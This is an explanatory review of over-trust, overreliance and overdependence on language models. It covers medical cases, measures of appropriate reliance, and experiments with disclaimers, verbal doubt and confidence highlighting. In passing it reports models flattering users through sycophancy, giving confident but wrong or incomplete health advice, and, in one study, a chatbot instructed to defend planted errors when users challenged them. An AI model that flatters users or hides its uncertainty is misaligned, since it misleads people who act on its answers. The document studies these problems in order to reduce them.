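# Technical measures against over-trust in and overdependence on language models

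## What over-trust, overreliance and overdependence mean

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are computer programs that write text in response to text. People use them for facts, computer code, advice and company. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from a model. Overdependence means handing over so much of one's thinking or social life to a model, month after month, that one ends up worse off, even if most of its answers were fine. Over-trust, the belief that a model is more reliable than it is, may lead to either.

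A case from a Swiss hospital shows how ordinary overreliance can look. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who began to see double in the days after a heart procedure. His doctor put it down to harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it happened again. When it did, he already wondered about a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked ChatGPT, then running on an early model, whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. It answered yes, listed medication, blood pressure and nerve stimulation as causes, advised him to inform his doctor, and added that such disturbances mostly pass by themselves. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode made him call an ambulance.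 The doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief failure of the blood supply to the brain, and he recovered fully.

Nothing in that answer was flatly false, but it was incomplete. When Saenger and colleagues repeated the question and asked directly about a stroke, the reply acknowledged the possibility and advised against delaying care. The man's doctor had also reassured him, and he wanted reassurance, so the chatbot was not solely to blame. Still, this case is better documented than most because the chat log survives. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* covers a more famous case, in which a 60-year-old poisoned himself with sodium bromide. His doctors never saw the conversation and, as The Jerusalem Post quotes them, will never know for certain what ChatGPT's output was.

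Even rare failures add up when so many people use language models. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), cites OpenAI's figure of over 230 million people a week who use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Companies and researchers have tried many changes to the models, their output and the interfaces around them. Which of these changes reduce overreliance or overdependence, and has anyone validated any of them?

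### An attitude, a behaviour and a pattern

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust, an emotional or attitudinal stance, from reliance, which is observable behavior. Over-trust is therefore the belief that a model is right more often, or on more subjects, than it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of overreliance, adopting a wrong output and delegating a task that one should not delegate. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring a right answer. Appropriate reliance means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

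Overdependence develops over time. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as a pattern in which people substitute the machine for their own judgement, learning and autonomy. Their description also covers emotional life, where a chatbot may displace other people. They think overreliance and overdependence can reinforce each other, but that either can occur alone.

Over-trust doesn't always lead to overreliance. Someone may believe that a chatbot never errs but use it only for soup recipes, and make no bad decision because of that false belief. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a judge distrusts a program that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending, after a bad experience with it, but still bases the sentence on its estimate because he has no alternative or because it takes the responsibility off him. A student who has a model write every essay may know exactly how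 often it errs, and catch every error, but never learn to write. Delegating any one essay may do him no harm, and the harm comes from delegating them all. Overdependence therefore needs its own name, because it can't be reduced to many separate cases of overreliance.

In real cases, the three are hard to separate. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT produced the schedule she followed to cut her anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days. Her neurologist said he would not have considered it, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). According to the complaint, as summarised in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), she was also sending over 1,500 messages a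 week by 2025 and speaking less with her parents, which would be signs of overdependence. Yet the *New York Times*, which reviewed the chat logs, found at least 158 expressions of concern about the taper. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if the complaint and the logs are accurate, she doubted the schedule while she was following it.

### Four cases that test the definitions

If a programmer pastes in code from a model without reading it and the code is correct, whether he overrelied depends on the definition. Eckhardt and colleagues report that overreliance is usually counted as following incorrect advice. By that count the programmer did well, because the advice he followed was correct. This seems too lenient, since he would have pasted in a security hole just as readily. Ibrahim and colleagues use two definitions. To count cases in a public database of AI incidents, they defined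 overreliance as relying on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, which includes what the programmer did. When they propose better measurements, they define it as relying on the model and failing to get the desired outcome, which excludes him because his code was correct.

If a worker thinks poorly of a chatbot but uses its wrong answer because a report is due in ten minutes, that is overreliance without over-trust. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time and effort. A warning that the model makes mistakes would give this worker no new information, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect the problem. A quicker way to check the answer might solve it. Using a doubtful answer may still be sensible when an error would be trivial and a late report would cause serious problems.

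Someone who does all their arithmetic on a calculator depends on it and has probably lost some skill. Hardly anyone minds, because the calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain. Dependence becomes overdependence only when it harms the person. Ibrahim and colleagues think language models differ from calculators because the models are not yet reliably correct, and because the skills at risk, such as critical reasoning, writing and judgement, are the ones people need for everything else, including checking the model. More accurate models weaken the argument from reliability but not the concern about foundational skills, which rests on a prediction about what people lose and needs its own evidence.

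The patient is the hardest of the four cases. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which investigators asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely take Paxlovid, a covid drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT confidently reported no interaction, though any prescriber would recognise the danger. Suppose a real patient asks the same question and gets the same answer. The model has given him good answers for years, he knows no pharmacology, and he has nobody to consult, so he takes both drugs.

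He overrelied if we judge by the outcome, because he followed advice that was wrong. But given what he could have known, it was sensible to trust a source with a good record. The outcome gives no reason to fault the programmer, but he was careless given what he knew and could have checked.

The choice of standard matters a good deal for the choice of remedy. The programmer needs only to read the code, so an interface that makes him stop and read might be enough. The patient cannot judge his answer by rereading it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is right 95 times in 100 and that he cannot tell the good answers from the bad. If an alarming notice then leads him to reject twenty answers at random, he avoids one error on average and discards nineteen correct answers. He would be helped by a more accurate model, a signal of doubt that appears where the model is in fact likely to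 be wrong, or advice from a pharmacist.

The assumption that he could not have checked rarely holds in practice. The man in the Swiss case had instructions to go to the emergency department. What a person ought to know includes how easy it would be to check and how bad an error would be, so a record of 95 correct answers in 100 may justify following a recipe but not mixing heart drugs. An experimenter can seldom reconstruct all this. It is far easier to apply the outcome standard by inserting a wrong answer on purpose and counting who follows it. The resulting figure for "overreliance" may include both careless programmers and blameless patients.

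### What the study of automation contributed

The vocabulary predates chatbots. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation, meaning machines that take over human functions, from its misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect). Eckhardt and colleagues recount that Parasuraman and Riley also had a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. They thought abuse could lead to both misuse and disuse, so they recognized early on that the fault may lie in the design rather than the user.

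The field's notion of trust calibration comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. On this view, trust can be too high or too low. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of medical chatbots, applies the idea to patients, who need enough confidence in the advice to consider it but must also be ready to question it or seek professional confirmation when it may be wrong.

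Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system even against contrary evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues divided the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. Anwar and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to chatbots in their research agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. A user commits an error of omission by not verifying a response, and an error of commission by acting on it, even where it contradicts what the user knows. The Swiss patient arguably made both errors, since he suspected a stroke, did not ask about one, and stayed at home because of the reply. Anwar and colleagues write that overreliance can result in automation bias, while Ibrahim and colleagues list the bias among the explanations of overreliance. The second view fits the definitions better, because automation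 bias is a tendency and overreliance is behavior that the tendency can explain.

### Why fluent text invites over-trust

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, by running a very large amount of writing through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The model then composes an answer by adding one likely fragment after another. Nothing in this procedure checks the answer against the facts. In a further stage, people rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that people rate highly. According to the research that Ibrahim and colleagues collect, raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and training on their ratings can also amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

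A person who can write three orderly paragraphs on drug interactions has usually studied them, so fluency is a fair sign of knowledge in people. A language model writes equally fluent paragraphs whether or not their content is right, and Ibrahim and colleagues write that readers come to confuse stylistic polish with reliability. Anwar and colleagues add that a model can give a plausible but incorrect rationale for its answer, which makes it look even more expert.

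The breadth of what language models can do makes this worse. People use a calculator only for arithmetic, but they may ask a chatbot that was right about a tax form about chest pain too. It will answer in the same even tone, and people are poor at inferring from its successes in one field where it will fail in another. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as models make fewer errors and write more convincingly, the remaining errors become harder to spot. This is not yet an empirical finding, but it gives some reason not to wait for better models to solve the problem.

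### Technical interventions and the open question

A technical intervention is a change to the model, its output or its interface. Ibrahim and colleagues sort remedies by whether they act on the model, the system around it or the user. The first two kinds are technical interventions. For example, developers can train the model to express doubt, or add an extra click before a user accepts an answer. Teaching users how language models fail is not a technical intervention, and neither is paying people for accuracy or passing a law.

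A simple disclaimer can be a legal measure or a technical one. OpenAI's terms of use, as quoted by Live Science, tell customers not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". That sentence is part of a contract and doesn't change what users see on the screen. If it appeared under every answer, it would be part of the interface, and one could test whether anybody heeds it. A court could also impose a technical measure. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, blames reassurance from ChatGPT for keeping him at home before a pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him. He is asking for damages and, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), for an order that would make the chatbot end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. It would take an experiment to find out whether this feature gets people to a doctor sooner.

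Ibrahim and colleagues argue that technical remedies matter as well as regulation and education, because regulators cannot act on overreliance without a way to detect it, and teaching users to be cautious has limited effect while the product itself encourages the opposite. Some people think technical remedies are beside the point because the causes lie in institutions and society. Anwar and colleagues are slightly more doubtful about technical remedies than Ibrahim and colleagues are. They write that the flaws that undermine trust in language models look hard to fix soon, so technical research alone may not be enough.

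Their agenda also presents overreliance most plainly as an unsolved problem. One of its numbered open questions is "How can we mitigate the potential harms arising from overreliance on LLMs?", and the companion question is how to stop users from growing numb to disclaimers. They describe disclaimers as the common tactic, concede that their effect can fade, and suggest different colours for different grades of warning. They recommend studies with several types of user, and coding assistants as a test bed, since programming tasks are often well-posed and vary in difficulty. They also worry that, in the longer term, people who outsource writing and similar work will lose the skill, students above all. They cite no remedy that had been shown to work. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues still acknowledged a general lack of empirical evidence on overreliance in practice, which they attributed partly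 to the absence of valid ways to measure it when people use language models.

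## How appropriate reliance is measured

Researchers measured reliance on machines long before ChatGPT, mostly in tasks far simpler than a conversation. Nearly all of their measures come from one kind of experiment, which psychologists first used to study how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question alone, sees advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The experimenter knows the right answers and makes sure that some of the advice is wrong.

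### The standard experiment

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical version in which 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the reviews came from real guests, and online workers had made up the rest. Participants practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged 16 more without it. For each review they gave a verdict and rated their confidence, saw a computer program's verdict, and then gave a new verdict and confidence rating. Half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the program. Each correct decision earned 12 cents on top of a fixed payment. The program, a text classifier much simpler than a language model, was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight of them.

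The step-by-step design records a person's answer before showing them the advice, because people can agree with a machine without relying on it. If a doctor and a program both miss a tumour, the program's advice may have led her to abandon the right diagnosis, or she may have missed it on her own. Only a record of what she thought beforehand can distinguish the two cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this design, while four showed the question and the advice together (some did both). Showing both at once is closer to ordinary use, since hardly anyone writes down an answer before asking a chatbot. Committing to an answer may also make people more likely to defend it, so the step-by-step design could understate how easily they follow a chatbot in ordinary use.

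### Rates, fractions and weights

The simplest measures count separately what people do with wrong advice and with right advice:

Overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice received

Underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice received

A participant who receives eight wrong verdicts and goes along with six of them has an overreliance rate of 75%. Neither formula needs a first answer, so both can mistake agreement for reliance. The switch fraction avoids this by leaving out every question on which the user and the model agreed from the start:

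Switch fraction = switches to the model's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the model's

Where the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, sees the model's estimate of 60,000 and changes her answer to 55,000, she has moved 15,000 of the 20,000 between her guess and the model's, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it entirely. (If her first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.) Both the switch fraction and the weight of advice measure how much people rely on a model, but not whether they should, since a high value is desirable only if the model is right.

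Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure in two parts, which uses the first answer and the correctness of the advice together:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases of right advice after a wrong first answer

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice after a right first answer

Both parts run from 0 to 1, and someone who scored 1 on both would accept every correction and resist every error. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 1 also gives an overreliance rate, but a narrower one, because it counts only cases in which the user gave up a right answer. Two studies that report "overreliance" may therefore have counted different things. Raees and Papangelis found that the measures were still fragmented in 2026.

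In the hotel experiment, participants who saw no highlighting had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the first figure makes this doubtful. There were only two possible verdicts, so the two measures together cover every disagreement between participant and program. When they disagreed with the program, these participants switched to its verdict in 29.6% of cases when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own verdict, and did so about equally often in both situations. With highlighting, participants switched in 38.9% of cases when the program was right and 30.6% when it was wrong, so they had begun to tell the difference, though only the rise in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.05). Their average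 trust in the program, on a seven-point scale, was 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without, so a study that measured only trust would have missed this change.

The two parts of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people better at accepting right advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score can hide this difference, so a reader could easily mistake a higher score for a reduction in overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in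 another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), so the gain must have come from following right advice.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Even the two-part measure doesn't show how serious a mistake in reliance is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definitions can lead to contradictions. Suppose people with a model's help do better than people alone, but worse than the model alone. They would have done better by following the model more, which suggests underreliance. But if most of their individual mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, those mistakes would count as overreliance.

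Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the model from whether they pick the right occasions. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the model when the two disagree, which is the switch fraction under another name. Then they compare real participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations, and makes the best possible use of them. The comparison needs four scores:

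- R₀, the baseline: what she would score if she had to follow the same party every time, so the better of the human alone and the model alone.
- R, the benchmark: what she would score if she could choose case by case.
- Rₘ: the best she could do if she had to follow the model exactly as often as the participants did.
- B: what the participants in fact scored.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that working together could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

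Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose a user and a model disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions and each is right on ten. Always following either one gives ten right answers, so R₀ is 10. If the questions contain enough clues to work out who is right, R is 20. The user switches to the model's answer on ten questions, which is the ideal number, but the model is right on only five of those. This gives her ten right answers in total, so her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 100%. A warning that made her follow the model less often would not help, because she already follows it the right number of times and errs only in which questions she follows it on.

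In a well-known experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from a model about as good as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve the results because they led people to overrely on the model. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people followed the model somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that loss depends on how well an ideal decision-maker could have done, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. The main calculation in effect gives this decision-maker hindsight, so it makes the loss look larger than it was. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation supports the same conclusions.

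The baseline is also useful for checking whether an experiment can detect good teamwork. In another reanalysed experiment, which also used hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that always following it was close to the best possible policy. Participants could add almost nothing, so the experiment could hardly have shown good teamwork however they behaved.

### When less overreliance means more mistakes

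A remedy can lower the overreliance rate and still lower users' scores. In an invented example, a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and users accept 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Users who reject a wrong answer then get the question right half the time, while those who reject a right answer get it wrong. They score 76 by accepting right answers and another 2 by rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 78. The designers then add a warning, and acceptance falls to 85% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. The overreliance rate drops from 80% to 50%, but the score also drops, to 73. If the model were right on only 50 questions, the same warning would raise the score.

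| | Model right on 80, no warning | Model right on 80, warning | Model right on 50, no warning | Model right on 50, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 | 68 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected and question answered correctly | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Total score | 78 | 73 | 52.5 | 55 |

Whether the warning helps depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of questions the model answers correctly. Without the warning, users answer a share of 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) correctly, where 0.10 is the 20% of wrong answers they reject multiplied by their 50% chance of then being right. With the warning, the share is 0.85p + 0.25(1 − p). The warning therefore loses 0.10p on right advice and gains 0.15(1 − p) on wrong advice. These are equal when 0.10p = 0.15(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6, so the warning helps if the model is right less than 60% of the time and hurts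 if it is right more often.

The break-even point depends on how well people do without the model. In a task with only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. The gain from the warning is then 0.30(1 − p) instead of 0.15(1 − p), so the warning helps on balance as long as the model's accuracy is below 75%. If users can almost never find the right answer themselves, the warning helps on balance only if the model is very inaccurate.

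So a fall in overreliance alone does not show that anyone is better off. Whether a measure appears to help can also depend on how many wrong answers the experimenter includes. The program in the hotel experiment was right 86% of the time in general, but only half the time on the reviews that participants saw. With the questions and users in the table, the invented warning would raise the score by 2.5 points in a test with a similar selection, but would lower it from 83.1 to 76.6 once released with a model that is right 86% of the time.

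If a model errs once in a hundred answers, a study with 16 questions per person would need a great many participants to observe any overreliance. Including wrong advice in half the trials is an efficient way to estimate how people respond to it, but the resulting score is not a forecast of reliance in actual use. A study can report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately and then recalculate the score for the accuracy of the model that people will use, as above. This assumes that acceptance stays the same when errors become rarer, but people who meet few errors may well grow less watchful.

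The score also gives every mistake the same weight. In the 80-question case, the warning stops people from following six wrong answers, but also eight right ones. For trivia, that does more harm than good. If the six included advice to combine two dangerous drugs and the eight were harmless tips, most people would accept the trade-off. An experimenter can weight the outcomes to reflect this, but must then justify the weights.

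### Why conversations defeat these measures

All of these measures assume a question with a right answer, a piece of advice, and a moment when the user accepts or rejects that advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with language models often lack all three.

Someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot whether to leave her job may send forty messages, rewording her questions as she goes, and may have adopted the chatbot's framing of the choice long before it recommends anything. A switch fraction cannot be calculated for this conversation because there is no record of her own first answer and no single point at which she accepts or rejects advice.

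A model's advice may be partly right. An experimenter who had to mark ChatGPT's incomplete reply to the Swiss patient as right or wrong could defend either choice. A user can also accept only part of the advice, for example by accepting a model's facts but rejecting its reasoning, or by agreeing with an argument but ignoring the recommendation that follows from it. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether such a user relied on the model, which the usual measures don't show.

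Many conversations are about questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether to leave a job or how to make up with a brother. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few experiments on reliance on language models mostly avoid difficulties like this by asking people to judge whether factual statements are true or false. That is a sensible start, but success in such a test is little evidence that people would rely appropriately on a model's advice about their marriage.

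Proposed alternatives include measuring how much of a model's text survives in a user's final draft, tracing the model's influence turn by turn, recording whether users open the sources, and checking days or weeks later whether users achieved what they wanted. The last method works best for open-ended advice, but judging that a user relied too little requires knowing that following the model would have worked, and researchers can't observe what would have happened. Comparing randomly assigned groups can show whether it would have worked on average, but not for any one person.

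### Patterns in conversation logs

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people worked with a chatbot. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave each 15 minutes per task with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. In the others, they summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a false ranking, to include 11 errors in its account of the article and 20 in its travel tips, and to defend them all if anyone objected. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work.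 For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches automatically, and kept the groups whose average overreliance score replicated in held-out data. Of the 54 remaining groups, 18 had notably high or low scores, and from these they described five patterns.

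In the trip task, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. Low scorers pasted one to three times and often edited the result. In the summary task, high scorers scrolled fast and moved large blocks of text, while low scorers corrected particular words. No high-scoring group read the instructions slowly at the start. In the ranking task, low scorers read the chatbot's reply and then ranked the items themselves, while high scorers returned to the reply for each item.

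In the fifth pattern, nine participants in the ranking task had doubts about the chatbot's answers but still had high overreliance scores. They paused, typed and deleted text, and then questioned the chatbot. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" This would be a problem for any remedy that only makes users hesitate. However, the chatbot's instructions to defend its errors surely contributed, and a model that admitted its mistake when challenged might have produced the opposite result.

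If these patterns hold up, an interface could use them to intervene while someone is working and leave careful users alone, but that is still a long way off. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. They had told participants to use the chatbot and to take the work seriously or risk a pay cut, so some of the hasty copying may reflect the deadline and the rules. The study also gave every segment of a log the score for the whole task, so no one knows whether a given minute of pasting let an error in. Pasting without reading does no harm when the text is correct, as with the programmer whose unread code worked. Liu and colleagues could link pasting to overreliance only because they had planted the errors and could count how many remained.

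### Similarity to the model's text

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured reliance without planting errors. They asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and write two pieces about it, one analytical and one creative. Each person saw an AI suggestion for only one of the two. Welzel and Vincent then measured how closely each piece resembled the suggestion for that task. Any two texts about the same story will have something in common, so they used the similarity between the suggestion and the work of people who had never seen it as a baseline.

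Welzel and Vincent used four measures, each of which rises as the texts become more alike. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. It rose from 0.093 among people without a suggestion to 0.108 among people with one. Similarity of structure, which takes account of the words' grammatical roles, rose from 0.025 to 0.042, and the match in positive or negative tone rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity of meaning rose from 0.642 to 0.676, which could be due to chance. They call their tests exploratory, and the result for word overlap is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

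The effects came mainly from the analytical task, in which the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, the suggestion was a list of points, and only tone changed significantly. Because the kind of task and the kind of suggestion varied together, this experiment can't separate their effects, so it doesn't establish that models should offer outlines instead of finished text.

Similarity is also not the same as overreliance, as Welzel and Vincent stress, and they call what they measured adoption. The suggestions contained no errors, and a writer who borrows a good sentence may have improved her essay. They think adoption becomes a concern when writers don't notice it, when the task was meant to make them think, or when the text no longer expresses what they believe. A similarity score can't establish any of these. It could still help test whether a change to an interface makes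 people's writing more their own, provided that someone also judges the writing.

Other researchers have gone back to asking people about their reliance. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) start from the same complaint, that essays have no right answer against which to score reliance. They tested a 20-item questionnaire on 382 American undergraduates. It separates students who use a model deliberately, or only for surface work such as polishing, from those who also hand over the ideas and the argument. Handing these over is closer to overdependence than anything the rates and fractions measure. But students may not describe their habits accurately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of their reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how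 often they followed its advice. And because the students were surveyed only once, we can't tell from their answers whether those who hand over most of their writing now will write worse in a year.

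## Warnings and stated uncertainty

The simplest remedy for over-trust is to tell people that the model may be wrong. A fixed disclaimer is the same under every answer and requires no information about the particular answer. The model can also express doubt in its wording ("I'm not sure, but..."), or the interface can show a confidence signal, such as a percentage, coloured highlighting or a traffic light. These two methods can vary from one answer to the next, so they could direct users to the answers that most need checking. For that, developers need an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right.

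### How a model's confidence is computed

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and developers can record these probabilities. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with the letter B, and gave B a probability of 0.92, developers can reasonably use 0.92 as its confidence because the whole answer is one letter. In ordinary prose, a token's probability depends on the choice of words as well as the facts. A model that could equally well write "large" or "big" gives neither word a high probability, even if the size is not in doubt. A model may also give a wrong word a probability close to 1 if the mistake is common in its training text.

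Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is also generated text and may not match the model's accuracy. Maximin Lange tested language models on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave fluent recommendations for patients whose circumstances their training had not covered, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case.

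A third method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. One formula for this is

Confidence = 1 − H ÷ log₂ k

where k is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. (To calculate H, multiply each answer's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign.) Suppose a model answers a question with four options 20 times. If it gives the same answer every time, H is 0 and the confidence is 1. If it chooses each option five times, H is 2, which equals log₂ 4, and the confidence is 0. With 18 answers for one option and two for another, H is about 0.47 and the confidence about 0.77. This method multiplies the cost of an answer, and a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times still gets a confidence of 1.

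Whichever method they use, designers have to show the confidence score in a way users will understand. They might add "I'm not sure" to any answer that scores below 60%, or colour it red. The threshold determines how many right answers get a warning and how many wrong ones don't.

### When a signal is worth having

A model that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help anyone decide which answers to check. For that, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination. They often measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 40%. The right answer has the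 higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75.

Even a warning that is good at telling wrong answers from right ones can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a warning appears on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the warning marks 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so it is justified 60% of the time. If a better model gets 95 right, the same warning marks 3 wrong answers and, on average, 9.5 right ones, so it is justified only 24% of the time. It is then reasonable for users to learn to discount it.

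Even a good confidence estimate doesn't help users who never see it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right, and compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence. When people saw the model's default explanations, they overestimated its accuracy, and their judgements distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence scores did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

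Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed. This is good evidence that the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their errors, and that this information was missing from the usual explanations. But the participants were judging answers, so the experiment measured trust, not whether people would also have stopped acting on the wrong answers.

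### Doubt put into words

In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the search engine's answers contained first-person expressions of doubt, such as the one in the title, participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the improvement to less overreliance on wrong answers, although some overreliance remained.

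Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. A significant result for first-person doubt and an insignificant one for impersonal doubt don't show that the two phrasings differ in effect, since the weaker effect may also be real.

The experiment shows that people respond when a model expresses doubt in words. In a released product, the model would also have to express doubt where it is warranted, and training that rewards a confident tone makes this harder.

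### Three interventions compared

Researchers had mostly tested such remedies one at a time. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three of them in one experiment. They recruited 400 people in the United States and analysed answers from 397. Each person answered two difficult five-option logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. Good and bad advice were equally common.

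One group saw the model's advice unchanged. For a second group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information, because the model might not know the full context.

A third group saw uncertainty highlighting based on the model's token probabilities. Words with a log probability below −1 (a probability below about 37%) appeared in red, and those between −1 and −0.5 (about 37% to 61%) in pink. The researchers told participants on each page that red meant uncertain and pink slightly uncertain, but not how they had determined this.

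The last group received advice that supported an answer without stating it. On the logic questions, the model paraphrased the option it supported. On the jar task, the researchers removed the final step of the calculation, so participants had to do it themselves.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which people followed advice that differed from their first answer. Advice counts as good if following it would have improved the answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

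| | Logic, good advice followed | Logic, bad advice followed | Jars, good advice followed | Jars, bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, all three interventions reduced overreliance, though the result for the disclaimer was borderline (p = 0.05). Highlighting and the unstated answer seem to have reduced reliance in general, because people in these groups also followed less of the good advice, although that drop could be due to chance. If the figures for highlighting are taken at face value, people followed good advice 14 points less often and bad advice 18 points less often. Highlighting would therefore lower accuracy wherever the model was right in more than about 56% of disagreements, even if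 everyone who rejected bad advice already had the right answer.

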